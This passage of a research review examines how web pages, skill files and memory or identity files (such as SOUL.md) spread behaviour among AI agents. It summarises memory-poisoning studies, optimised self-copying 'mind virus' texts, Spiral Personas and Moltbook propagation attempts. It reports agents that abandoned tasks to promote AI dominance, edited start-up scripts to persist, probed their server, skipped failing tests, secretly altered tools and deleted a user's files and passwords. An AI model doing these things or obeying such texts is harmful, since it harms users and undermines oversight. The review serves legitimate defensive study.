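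Labels seem to work in the opposite direction. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models earlier answers to questions about reading comprehension, reasoning and morality, and attributed the answers to friends, human experts or other language models. The models conformed most to the answers attributed to experts, even when those answers were wrong. This tests only the effect of the label, whoever the real author is, but it suggests that an agent might follow a page less if it identifies the page as AI-written. Grok 4, which took its surname from pages about an earlier Grok's posts, doesn't help settle this either, because the earlier Grok shared its name as well as its maker.

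### Skills from a model's own runs and from other models'

Skill files provide more direct evidence, because several research teams have given the same file to different models. In SkillsBench, three models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skill, so it seems doubtful that models gain a strong advantage from using their own text.

*WikiSkill* (2026) describes a system that develops skills from a model's own attempts at tasks. Three models (Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemini-3.5-Flash) served as both authors and readers on four benchmarks. The averages below come from the published scores and weight every author and every reader equally in both columns, so a good author or a strong reader can't explain a difference between the columns.

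| Benchmark | Model's own skills | Skills from the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| SealQA | 41.9 | 42.0 |
| SpreadSheet | 59.8 | 42.4 |
| OfficeQA | 47.6 | 43.2 |

On spreadsheets, models did much better with skills they had written themselves. They did somewhat better on office documents, and no better or slightly worse on the other two. The spreadsheet result partly reflects differences in the models' ability. The smallest model's skills contained workarounds for its weaknesses, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, and these cut Gemini's score from 50.5% with no skill to 18.1%. Without the smallest model, the gap on spreadsheets shrinks from 17 points to about 9.

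A deeper problem is that the system kept a change to a skill only if it improved the results of the model the skill was being developed for. Each skill was therefore fitted to one model, which should do well with it whoever wrote the text. *SkillRevise* (2026) has the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41 of 57 tasks with skills revised for it and 33 with skills made for GPT-5.5, and three other models showed similar gaps. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), GPT-5.2's pass rate was 69.8% with its own skills and 65.0% with those from Claude Opus 4.6.

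In other studies, the quality of the model that wrote the text mattered more than whether the same model read it. *SkillCraft* (2026) had Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models each write skills for eight hard tasks, then ran all four models with each set. Every model completed all the tasks with Claude's skills. With Gemini's skills, Claude used 69.2% fewer tokens than with none, while Gemini used only 14.8% fewer. Belikova and colleagues found that skills drawn from several models' runs led to 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from any single model's runs. If models were especially receptive to their own kind of text, mixing in other models' experience should have lowered accuracy.

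### Crossing every author with every reader

To settle whether models respond more to their own text, researchers would have several models each write the developer's log and a matched control page, and then have every model read every pair. They would measure the transmission effect on skipped tests for each combination. An own-text effect would show up as a bonus k in

effect = average + author's strength + reader's susceptibility + k (only if author and reader are the same model)

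An invented example with two models shows why the full grid is necessary. The figures are transmission effects in percentage points.

| | Log by model A | Log by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A reads | 20 | 14 |
| Model B reads | 12 | 10 |

Model A responds 6 points more to its own log than to B's. B also responds 2 points more to A's log than to its own, so A may write more persuasive logs. Averaged over both models, the response is 15 points to a model's own log and 13 to the other model's, an own-text effect of 2 points. Testing only model A would have given an estimate of 6 points.

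The grid would also need human authors, because without them it could show only that models prefer their own text to other models' text. Researchers should remove author labels, given what Bajaj and Tiganj found, and should not adjust the pages to suit any reader. If they found a bonus, they could have a third model paraphrase the pages. If the bonus then disappeared, that would suggest it came from the wording; if it survived, it probably came from the content. Including closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen, would show whether the bonus shrinks gradually as models become less related, as it does in Tang and colleagues' training experiments. In those experiments, good teachers could also be poor students, and poor teachers good students, which is another reason to estimate the author's strength and the reader's susceptibility separately.

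Researchers have run parts of this design. The skill grids cross author models with reader models but measure task completion, not dispositions. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest to measuring conduct. It paired eight models as persuader and persuaded in ambiguous moral scenarios, and compared the choices the persuaded models said they would make before and after. The models varied far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. This suggests that the reader matters more, though the models were older and the choices hypothetical. Nobody appears to have run the full grid with retrieved pages, matched controls and a measure of what agents do.

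### A thousand agents and one page

The concern about identical readers doesn't depend on models responding differently to text they wrote themselves. Suppose that 1,000 agents read the same page about failing tests, and that the page has a 10% chance of swaying any given model. For simplicity, assume that if the page sways a model, it sways every instance of that model. The agents might all run on one model, or on ten independent models with 100 agents each.

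| | One model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of agents swayed | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that no agent is swayed | 90% | 35% |
| Chance that at least 500 are swayed | 10% | 0.16% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are swayed | 10% | one in ten billion |

The average harm is the same with ten models as with one, but it is distributed very differently. With ten models, at least one agent is swayed about two times in three, and somebody is likely to notice while most of the builds are still sound. The chance that all ten agents are swayed is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in ten billion. With one model, usually nothing happens, but one time in ten every build ships with its tests switched off.

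Real instances are less uniform, because their contexts differ and token sampling is partly random. If a susceptible model skipped tests in only 60% of runs, all 1,000 agents would almost never skip them together, but there would still be a 10% chance that about 600 of them skipped tests.

Real models are also less independent than the example assumes. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) cites research that found highly correlated reasoning and shared biases in different model families, which it attributes to overlapping training data and similar training methods. Suppose the ten models respond as a single model to one page in five, and independently to the rest. The expected number of agents swayed is still 100, but this modest overlap raises the chance that all 1,000 are swayed from one in ten billion to 0.2 × 0.1, or one in fifty. Using several companies' models therefore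 helps, but much less than multiplying the probabilities suggests.

Models differ in how they respond to the same text. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), one skill file raised scores by 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 9.5 for a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. Agents running on different models would therefore not all react to a page in the same way, provided they work separately.

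Agents that can see each other's choices may start making similar ones. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents saw which items other agents were recommending, and in every model tested this shifted their recommendations away from those they made independently. GPT-5's shift was close to that of people in an earlier study, which used different materials, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large. If the first few agents on a project read a web page and then skip the failing tests, later agents may copy them without having read the page.

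## Lasting change and repeated spread through memory and identity files

A session is one continuous run of work with a single context. When it ends, the developer's log normally stops influencing the agent, unless the agent has saved something from the log.

Agent software often encourages such saving because an agent that starts from nothing each time repeats its mistakes. The software lets the model keep notes and loads them in later sessions. The notes are meant to preserve useful lessons, but they can preserve a bad habit just as easily.

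### Memory files and identity files

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through agents' memory, describes the process formally. Each session handles one task, and before session t begins, the memory system selects some stored text for it:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the new task, M_{t−1} is the state of the memory after the previous session, ρ is the system's method of choosing text from that memory, and c_t is the text that enters the new context. After each session, the system updates the memory from a record of the session, which includes the output of every tool and therefore any web page the agent opened. The attacker in this set-up controls only what a tool returns. They can't alter the memory system, the system prompt or the user's requests, but some of their words may be in the memory when the next session starts.

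*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with two plain-text files. MEMORY.md is a running log of its interactions, and SOUL.md sets out its personality, values, limits and communication style. SOUL.md is an identity file, which the agent can edit and the software loads into the system prompt at every start. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running autonomous agents, uses a file of this name. *Bad Memory* (2026) lists SOUL.md beside the project instruction files CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which people usually write, though an agent with access to the project's files may be able to change them too.

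Whether later instances see a note depends on which file it is saved in. If the agent writes "skip flaky integration tests" in MEMORY.md, a later instance sees the line only if it opens the file or the memory system selects the line. If the agent writes it in SOUL.md, every later instance starts with the line at the top of its context, among the instructions that define its character.

Some designs make it harder for an agent to lose its original character. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation for measuring how agents' identities drift, gives each agent a fixed initial profile and a current profile that it can edit only during periods of reflection. The agent sees both when it chooses an action, so the original can't disappear. The researchers point out, however, that showing an agent both profiles may suggest to it that they expect it to change.

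### From a page to the next reader

Suppose the agent reads the log, adopts the developer's approach, at least for this build, and saves a note about it. Later instances shorten the note or merge it with others, and may drop the detail that it concerned three tests in one project. The next reader could be another instance of the same agent, a colleague's agent that shares the project folder, or a stranger's agent if the note reaches the web.

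The chain can break at any of these steps, but it can also continue without one of them. An agent that logs everything might save the developer's trick without using it, and a later instance might follow the note without knowing where it came from. Models that repeatedly rewrite skill files tend to lose whatever they wouldn't have written unprompted, which could help by deleting an odd habit or hurt by deleting the warning that limited it.

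In the attacks tested in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), web pages, documents and code repositories led assistants to store a false memory about the user. This worked up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi-K2.6. When a later conversation retrieved the false memory, the assistant took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. This range excludes conversations that did not retrieve the memory, so the full attack, from page to action, succeeds less often than these figures suggest.

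*MemSecBench* (2026) followed planted text from when it was written to memory through later use and repair, and found that every tested combination of agent software and model was susceptible. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that truncating memory, summarising it and ranking entries for retrieval did not reliably remove malicious instructions, and that an affected agent could still appear useful on normal tasks. The developer's log was not designed to be remembered, as all of these texts were, so an agent is probably much less likely to save it, but these studies don't estimate how much less.

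Restoring an agent's original identity file may not bring back its original behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment with a GPT-4.1-mini agent whose original self-description emphasised careful reasoning. Under an edited version that emphasised short, decisive answers with few caveats, the agent built up a memory of users who rewarded speed and confidence. When the researcher restored the original description but kept the memory, the agent's behaviour did not return to what it had been. Memory alone can apparently sustain a change. But no condition combined the original description with the same impatient users, so the memory might have changed the behaviour even without the edit. Remembering what users prefer is also arguably part of an agent's job.

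Even within a session, removing the text that caused a change may not reverse it. When a long session fills the context, agent software often replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that some models' tone and self-description drifted over long coding sessions and that compaction did not reliably reset them. The models worked from recorded sessions, so the results don't cover drift that builds up in a model's own sessions.

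### A coding team with one convert

Papadopoulos and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, traced how ideas and goals spread when an agent adopts them and then passes them on. They call such an idea or goal a "mind virus" and the agent "infected". Agents in this study had to persuade each other in ordinary language, whereas in some earlier attacks the memory system copied the text automatically or a string of characters forced the model to repeat it.

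The first setting was a team of six agents working on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. Five took tasks from a queue and could run commands, edit shared files, message each other and write in their own memory files. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an ideology to spread. Two of the ideologies were fairly harmless: concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were the dominance of AI over people and the dominance of one country, which was tested in separate versions for China, America and Germany.

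The researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite a pool of candidate prompts over about nine generations, and they planted the ones that spread best. These prompts were far from typical web text. The researchers describe the process as a way to find prompts that work and do not claim that such prompts would arise naturally.

At the end, each of the five agents was told that its context was about to be wiped and given one turn to save whatever mattered to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause, for instance by designing a conservation tool. The strict threshold was necessary because the agents had been told to log their teammates' ideas, so a mention shows little. A team with a queue of coding tasks is also very unlikely to take up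 whale conservation unprompted, so the lack of a matched control matters less here than it would for a behavior like skipping tests.

The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideologies spread among agents on every model, except that DeepSeek's agents did not record the AI welfare ideology in memory, which the researchers attribute mostly to limited ability. The researchers optimised the harmful prompts only on Gemini, which may exaggerate the difference between models. But they did so because every attempt on Haiku had failed, which suggests that Haiku's resistance was real.

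Most of the spread came directly from the planted agent. In a second layout, it could message only one teammate, who would have to convince the others. Adoption was then low, although the idea still spread in some trials.

The agents' work changed along with their notes. A team of Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. In a Gemini team, agents abandoned their tasks to promote AI dominance, wrote manifestos and edited a start-up script so the message would persist. One of them probed the cloud server it was running on (this happened in 1 of 20 trials). Agents more often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined, including in conversations between two agents that had both started clean.

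### A chain of brief meetings

In the coding team, the planted agent could keep repeating its message. The second setting removed that advantage. Each agent had its own computer with an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md containing OpenClaw's default text. The researchers let two agents message each other for one session of ten turns each, then wiped the context, leaving only the files.

The researchers planted the text in the first agent's SOUL.md and ran a batch of parallel meetings between that agent and fresh ones. A language model read the fresh agents' files and judged which agents were infected, and those agents became the spreaders for the next batch. Each passage from one agent to another is a hop, and the infection rate is the share of fresh agents infected at each hop.

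The ideology chains ran for up to ten hops. An agent stayed in the chain if its files contained material it would probably pass on, even if little of the original idea remained. The researchers measured the ideology separately by giving infected agents prompts designed to bring it out, such as a request for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents.

The prompts from the coding team did poorly here. Two failed to convince the first fresh agent, the one about whales seldom lasted more than a few hops, and three lasted all ten hops but left little trace of the ideology in the agents' answers. New prompts optimised for the chain did better. Some kept their content mostly intact, while others kept a steady infection rate as the ideology faded. One chain began with the claim that agents owe their existence to American civilisation and ended with agents telling each other that they depended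 on Linux. Another began with AI rights and ended with a general promise to treat the next agent as real.

Papadopoulos and colleagues identify two causes of this drift. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite the default SOUL.md, so the new text blended with the file's advice about being helpful. Each agent also retold the idea in its own words, usually in a form that agents found easier to accept. Agents ten hops away no longer held the ideology, so a researcher who tracked only whether messages kept moving would have wrongly concluded that it was spreading.

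The optimised texts avoided the drift by instructing agents to copy them exactly. The researchers compare such texts to quines, computer programs that output their own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its SOUL.md with the whole text. Haiku tended to keep its SOUL.md and store the material in additional files. No harmful ideology spread among Haiku agents in this setting.

### Instructions to act and where agents saved them

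The researchers also built four texts that each asked agents to take a specific action: create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a tool so that it marked every code file they committed, delete a user's personal files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. After optimisation, all four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The texts presented the actions as useful or at least meaningful. In one published run, a Haiku agent deleted a user's research notes and passwords because it accepted that it was tidying a shared machine. It did so despite an instruction in its SOUL.md to treat its access to a person's files with respect. A fifth text, which asked agents to send out secrets, never spread on Haiku.

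The infection rate dropped a little at the second hop, where the text first mixed with the default SOUL.md, and then stayed roughly constant. The rate depended heavily on where the infected agent had saved the text. The table shows the results of meetings between infected and fresh agents.

| Where the infected agent held the text | Share of infected agents | Fresh agent infected | Infected agent failed to spread it | Fresh agent refused or failed to comply |
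|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, planted by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had saved the text only outside their identity file (SOUL.md) usually started the next session without noticing it, or dismissed it, and never raised it with the next agent. Per hundred meetings, they raised it in 31 and succeeded in 17 of those (55%), while agents with the text in their identity file raised it in 77 and succeeded in 55 (71%). So the identity file mattered mostly because the agent saw the instructions at the start of every session. But agents chose where to save the text, and part of the gap may be because those that kept it out of SOUL.md were less convinced by it.

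### How many agents each carrier has to meet

These figures give a rough estimate of when such a text would grow through a network. The chance that a typical infected agent infects a fresh one is the average over the two places where it may hold the text:

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 = 0.484 + 0.020 ≈ 0.50

If each infected agent meets m fresh agents, it infects 0.50 × m of them on average. The number of infected agents grows if that number is more than 1, so each has to meet more than about two fresh agents. The next table starts with one infected agent.

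| Fresh agents that each infected agent meets | New infections per infected agent | Expected new infections at the tenth hop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 63 |

If every agent saved the text only in ordinary files, each would have to meet about six others for the text to keep spreading. Even when each infected agent meets three others, text that starts with a single agent has about a 23% chance of dying out, because the first few meetings may all fail.

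The estimate assumes that no agent met already carries the text, but in a network of limited size, more and more meetings are with agents that do. It also assumes that all agents are equally susceptible. If half of them ran on an immune model, the chance would fall to 0.25 and the threshold would rise to four meetings. The estimate further assumes that the 88% holds whatever kind of agent did the spreading, and that nobody checks or restores the files. Above all, it assumes that real texts spread as well as ones selected for spreading, and that real meetings resemble those in the experiment, where two mostly idle agents were connected automatically and had ten turns each to talk.

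The chance of infection could also change from hop to hop. The researchers ran all four action texts for 20 hops, erasing every file except SOUL.md between sessions, and all four survived. Two kept reverting to nearly their original wording. The other two, the advertisement and the installation script, accumulated changes, and some of the new versions infected more agents than the originals in a follow-up test. In these more infectious versions, agents had softened commands, credited the text to a named agent or added a growing list of earlier carriers. Each version was tested in only 50 meetings, so the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points either way, and some of these improvements may be luck.

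### What lowered the spread

A short warning in the default SOUL.md worked best. The researchers added a paragraph saying that some agents had been infected with self-spreading patterns of thought, and that the agent should refuse anything it was asked both to do and to pass on. The action texts then stopped spreading completely, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its SOUL.md.

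Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat the warning by optimising texts against it on Haiku, through 15 generations and more than 150 candidates. None spread beyond one hop, and only one spread that far, about 5% of the time. They explain that agents stop passing a text on unless it contains an explicit and central instruction to do so, which is exactly what the warning describes. They don't rule out that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to set aside its rules, could get round the warning.

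The same reasoning suggests that the warning would do little against the developer's log or the skipping guide, because neither contains a request to pass it on. An agent could save the skipping habit in its notes without encountering anything the warning describes.

Giving agents a task also reduced the spread, mainly by distracting them. An infected agent would start its next session, find its half-finished project files and not mention the text to anyone. This protection is limited, because a distracted agent keeps the text in its SOUL.md and may spread it in a later session. Agents whose SOUL.md had been replaced with a note that it was still undefined were more susceptible than those with the default. A detailed personality gave no reliable protection; for example, an agent told to be a pirate accepted the installation script and reported its success in pirate slang.

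Spread also fell substantially when the agents' prompt said they had signed up for an agent network similar to social media. The messages still came directly from the other agent, so the framing alone made the recipients more suspicious.

Models differed widely in how susceptible they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even the first agent, which had the text planted in its own SOUL.md, refused it, removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was undefined. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, so greater capability alone did not protect a model. GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI dominance in the coding team, so a model can evidently reject a hostile ideology and still accept an installation script that looks like routine maintenance.

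The researchers describe Sonnet as behaving as though the warning were always in its system prompt, because it treats self-copying instructions as harmful in themselves. That would explain why attempts to optimise texts against it failed even when the requested action was harmless. But the texts had mostly been optimised on Haiku, so some models may have resisted them partly because the texts were suited to Haiku's weaknesses.

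### The viral persona

Many of the optimised texts sounded alike, whatever they were promoting. They referred to resonance and frequencies, described the agent as a node in a network or a carrier of memory, and called dull tasks protocols. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a viral persona. The style may recur because it helps ideas spread among models, or only because models tend to write this way when asked for a self-spreading text.

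To tell these apart, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write new texts without optimisation and compared them with texts that had spread well. The table shows the percentage of texts containing each theme.

| Theme | Newly written | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 29 | 22 |
| Protocols and establishing order | 85 | 93 |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96 | 99 |
| Invented technical language | 36 | 45 |
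| Science-fiction nodes and alignment | 86 | 79 |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50 | 14 |

During optimisation, three of these themes became slightly more common and three became less common. This suggests that they didn't strongly help a text to spread, and that most of the style was there from the start. The prompt given to Kimi explains some of the style. When the researchers removed its references to context wipes and identity files, consciousness and persistence appeared in 53% of new texts. Most other models they tried also favoured these themes, although Llama 3.3 largely didn't.

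The themes may still help the prompts spread a little. In the coding team, rewriting the prompts without them reduced spread, especially for the harmful ideologies. A rewrite that kept two of the themes also reduced it, though usually by less, so some of the loss came from changing an optimised text. For the actions, texts without the themes spread about as well on average as the originals. The researchers suggest that the themes' language may make a harmful idea more acceptable to a model or remind an infected agent to share it.

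They looked for the second effect inside two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B. They extracted a direction for the style in the same way as a persona vector, by comparing prompts full of the themes with plainly written ones. Among the role directions that Lu and colleagues had extracted, it was most similar to those for roles such as oracle and echo and least similar to those for roles such as student and teacher, so the style seems to lie far from the helpful Assistant. Steering the models along this direction made them message other agents more often when asked what they wanted to do. However, the themed prompts may also have urged sharing more strongly than the plain ones, in which case the direction could represent the urging and not the style.

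### A simulated social feed

The closest test of an agent reading a web page, with no partner to answer its questions and reassure it, used a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers also found little sign of ideas spreading from agent to agent on Moltbook itself. In the test, six agents first filled the copy with posts and comments. A fresh agent then browsed it, with the planted text in the newest post. If the agent saved the text in its files, the researchers wiped its context, moved the simulated clock forward by two hours and let it browse again. For the chain to continue, the agent had to write a new post that infected the next reader.

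Even after extensive optimisation on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, no text infected an agent at the second hop. This was true even for agents with no defined identity, and for a harmless text about belonging to the network. Some posts infected a first reader, but those readers had seen many other posts, often philosophical ones, and wrote about the text in that style, so their own posts contained only a diluted version. In direct messages, an infected agent could send the full text when its partner asked for it.

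The researchers got further only by using a malicious installation script. When an agent ran it, the script overwrote the agent's SOUL.md with the full text, so the spread didn't depend on what the agent remembered or chose to copy. This worked for one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4, and it didn't work on Haiku. They did not test further hops. A script that rewrites files is closer to an ordinary computer virus, and its success shows little about whether reading changes an agent.

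The simulation was small, and some of its features could have reduced the spread. Agents often recognised the same few usernames and may have seen little point in posting to those users again. The researchers still expect that spreading a text would be harder on the real network than in their copy of it.

A self-copying text spreads only if each agent that reads it also copies it, and that step failed here. A web page about test timeouts doesn't need to be copied, because a search engine can deliver the original to each agent that has the problem. Papadopoulos and colleagues make a similar point about social networks, where somebody could flood the site with posts because any post can reach any agent. The number of agents affected by an ordinary page would then depend on how many find it, how many adopt what it shows and how many save it where their later instances will read it.

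## What has been observed on the public web and in deployed agents

Outside the laboratory, nobody controls what a model reads. Researchers can see a text appear on the web and sometimes see models behave oddly afterwards, but they rarely know which pages a model opened and have no control group. A public case is convincing only if somebody published the text, a model read it, the model then acted differently, and it would not have done so without the text. The evidence for each of these conditions is usually weaker than for the one before.

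### Seeds, spores and the people who paste them

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began announcing on Reddit that they had "awakened" their chatbot, and posting long manifestos it had written about its own existence. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the LessWrong forum, the software engineer Adele Lopez calls these chatbot characters Spiral Personas because they keep returning to spirals, recursion and self-awareness.

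Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible cases by hand, mostly on Reddit. She avoided AI tools in case they sabotaged the work. She found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority had started with GPT-4o. Because OpenAI had released that model almost a year earlier, Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise. Activity fell in August, around the time OpenAI briefly retired GPT-4o.

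The users shared seeds, which are short prompts for bringing out the same sort of persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made spores, which are files that define a particular persona so that it can reappear later. Most spores were for personal use, though some users posted theirs widely. Seeds and spores both describe personas, and the chatbots wrote much of the text.

A seed reaches the next model when somebody finds it online and pastes it into a chat, so it arrives as the user's own message rather than as a page the model retrieved. Persona descriptions in a user's message can strongly affect what a model does, as the persona-based jailbreaks showed. People also relay conversations between two personas by copying each chatbot's reply into the other's chat. Lopez thinks the personas' elaborate greetings and sign-offs exist partly to show the user which part to copy. In one exchange,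 the chatbots switched to an encoding that people can't read at sight, and their users kept passing the messages along.

Lopez's own trials come closest to an experiment. She gave a few seeds to ChatGPT running GPT-5, and the expected kind of persona appeared about half the time. But she had no control text and judged the results herself, and a chatbot given a page of mystical prose will probably answer in mystical prose whether or not the page describes a persona. A fair test would compare each seed with an equally mystical text of the same length that describes no persona. It would then give the chatbot an ordinary job, such as the failing build, to see whether the persona affects its work as well as its tone.

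The cause is harder to establish in the cases Lopez collected. In the few transcripts she found, the user had often begun with a seed, but she also thinks that GPT-4o, almost alone among models, produced Spiral Personas spontaneously, without a seed. She chose accounts because they fitted the pattern. Users who pasted a seed and got an ordinary answer had little reason to post about it, so the accounts can't show how often seeds fail.

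### Parasites or believers

Lopez compares the relationship between user and persona to symbiosis, and calls it parasitism when it harms the user. She thinks most cases are harmful, mainly because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs, though she also describes benign ones. Parasites in nature don't need to intend anything, and her best guess is that these personas mostly came by accident to behave in ways that produce more of them.

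*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, keeps the comparison to parasites but argues that the parasite is a pattern of text that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely kind while the text behind it harms its users as it spreads. If this is right, readers can learn little about what a seed will do from how pleasant its character seems.

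The post also borrows predictions from biology. A persona that talks to one user for months does best if that user stays well enough to keep talking. A persona that spreads by getting its user to post on the web can do more harm and still spread, and one that spreads through the training data of future models can do the most, because the user only has to upload the text once. According to the post, distinct variants suited to each of these routes should therefore appear by late 2026, and if the phenomenon still looks uniform by then, that would be evidence against strong selection. Nobody appears to have compared cases across these routes yet, and doing so would be difficult if few cases remain.

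Some of the sharpest criticism of Lopez's post came in the comments. One commenter imagined an account of Christianity as an odd text that infects people and makes them build large halls where they read it aloud. Such an account would leave out that Christians think the text is true. On this view, users who believe their chatbot is a sentient being in trouble have an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, and are misguided altruists rather than hosts. When someone else defended studying the spread without considering the beliefs, the commenter replied that spreading consists of people's choices, so nobody can predict it without knowing what motivates them.

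Lopez replied that a host's good intentions don't make a parasite less of one, and that many of these users were also enjoying a sense of importance that the AI had encouraged. She had tried to write that most cases were harmless but found she couldn't honestly say so. She gave few details of the users' delusions because she didn't want to expose them to hostile attention. That's a decent reason, but it means readers can't check the claim that the word "parasite" depends on.

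The commenter seems right that people's beliefs are part of how a seed spreads, because a seed reaches another chatbot only if a person wants it to. Lopez accepts something close to this. According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, she told Rolling Stone that the AI systems are not coordinating and that people are organising themselves around the chats. An agent that searches the web can find a seed without a believer passing it on, but nobody in Lopez's cases tested whether a seed works on an agent that finds it this way.

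Another dispute is over why the personas sound alike. Many of them use "ache" to describe having no continuity after a chat ends. Lopez says she would expect such a word if they were truly sentient, but leaves open whether they arrived at it independently or picked it up from each other. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) objects that the models' training data overlap almost entirely, and that seeds and Reddit posts add more shared text. It proposes asking models from before the boom neutral questions about the gap between chats, and training two otherwise identical models, one with the Spiral material and one without.

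The critique also casts doubt on Lopez's view that the persona is the real agent. Her own evidence is that GPT-4o starts most cases while other models mainly sustain them, so much of the behavior must come from the model's weights.

Lopez reports that many manifestos are explicitly meant to get into the training data of the next models. Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that its public web data runs only up to May 2025, which would include at most the first weeks of the boom. The critique's claim that any model released after April 2025 was trained on this material is therefore hasty. A model with a search tool could have found the later material straight away.

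### Instructions on a network for agents

On Moltbook, which opened in early 2026, agents read published text without a person pasting it in. Agents write the posts, comment on them and vote. Many run on OpenClaw, so they can also act on a computer and keep files between sessions. If published text often changed agents' conduct, Moltbook would be a good place to notice it.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, measured how often agents post instructions. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any of a list of cues such as "use", "run", "should" and "how to". Of 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents, 7,173 (18.4%) qualified. This measure is very loose, since a post saying that agents should be kinder to each other would count the same as one that gives a command to run.

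Manik and Wang then sorted the comments by keyword. Most fell into none of their categories, approval was more common than warning, and insults were rare. Warnings such as "risky" or "don't do this" made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents regulating each other without human oversight. They call the difference significant, although they describe no statistical test. It might also come from the subject matter, since posts about running commands tend to attract comments about security. Keyword matching would count "It's risky to skip backups" as a warning even if the comment supported the post.

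The data contain 5,712 comments for the 39,026 posts, so at least 85% of the posts had no comment in the data set. Agents may still have read those posts and acted on them. Manik and Wang had no record of what agents did after reading, so the study shows that agents publish instructions and that other agents sometimes object, but not that the instructions changed what agents did.

### Agents that talk without adapting

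Another approach is to follow the same agents over time and see whether interacting with other agents changes them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) did this on Moltbook, which by their count had about 2.6 million registered agents. They represented each post's meaning as a vector. The average vector barely changed from one day to the next, while individual posts remained very different from each other.

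With tens of thousands of posts a day, the average would barely move unless the whole site changed subject, so the results for individual agents are more informative. Agents ignored community feedback and hardly adapted to the agents they interacted with. Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent writes about seems to come from its underlying model or its initial prompt. No agent or post had a lasting influence over the others.

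The study examined only what agents wrote, so an agent that read a post and changed a setting on its owner's computer without mentioning it would look unaffected.

### Attempts at self-spreading posts

Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose experiments produced texts that spread from agent to agent, also looked for such texts among 1.4 million Moltbook posts collected up to 18 March 2026. They first removed posts mentioning mbc-20, a token that was the subject of a long spam campaign, which left about 700,000. They then used a list of phrases such as "you must share" and "modify your soul" to narrow these to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of those, by about 400 authors, as real attempts to propagate something.

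The researchers next searched for possible responses by looking for posts that shared links, unusual words or ten-word sequences, or that had a similar overall meaning. One or a few agents had written the great majority of the posts in each cluster they found, although the clusters had at first looked like successful spread. When those agents stopped, nearly all the others did too.

The most prominent attempt was an invitation to post in m/askmoltys, a section of the site. It instructed agents to describe daily life with their human, paste the whole invitation at the end of their posts, and save this rule in their memory. Self-copying texts of this kind had spread well in the experiments. Seven accounts posted the invitation at such regular intervals that one person probably ran them all. Some other agents followed the instructions, but they stopped posting once the seven accounts did. As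 far as anyone can tell, no further agents picked up the text from them.

Those few compliant agents are probably the best evidence from Moltbook on whether a post can change what an agent does, because they posted where the text told them to. But nobody knows how many agents read the invitation and ignored it, or whether any owners told their agents to join in. Agents on Moltbook post anyway, so following this instruction differed little from their usual behaviour.

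The researchers found one partial exception, a religion for agents called Crustafarianism. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others stayed active for a while after it slowed down. The religion came with an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory with its own text, much like the script in the researchers' simulated network. Fewer than ten posts containing the command came from agents other than the main one. The religion was also popular with people, so some agents may have posted about it because their owners found the website and liked it.

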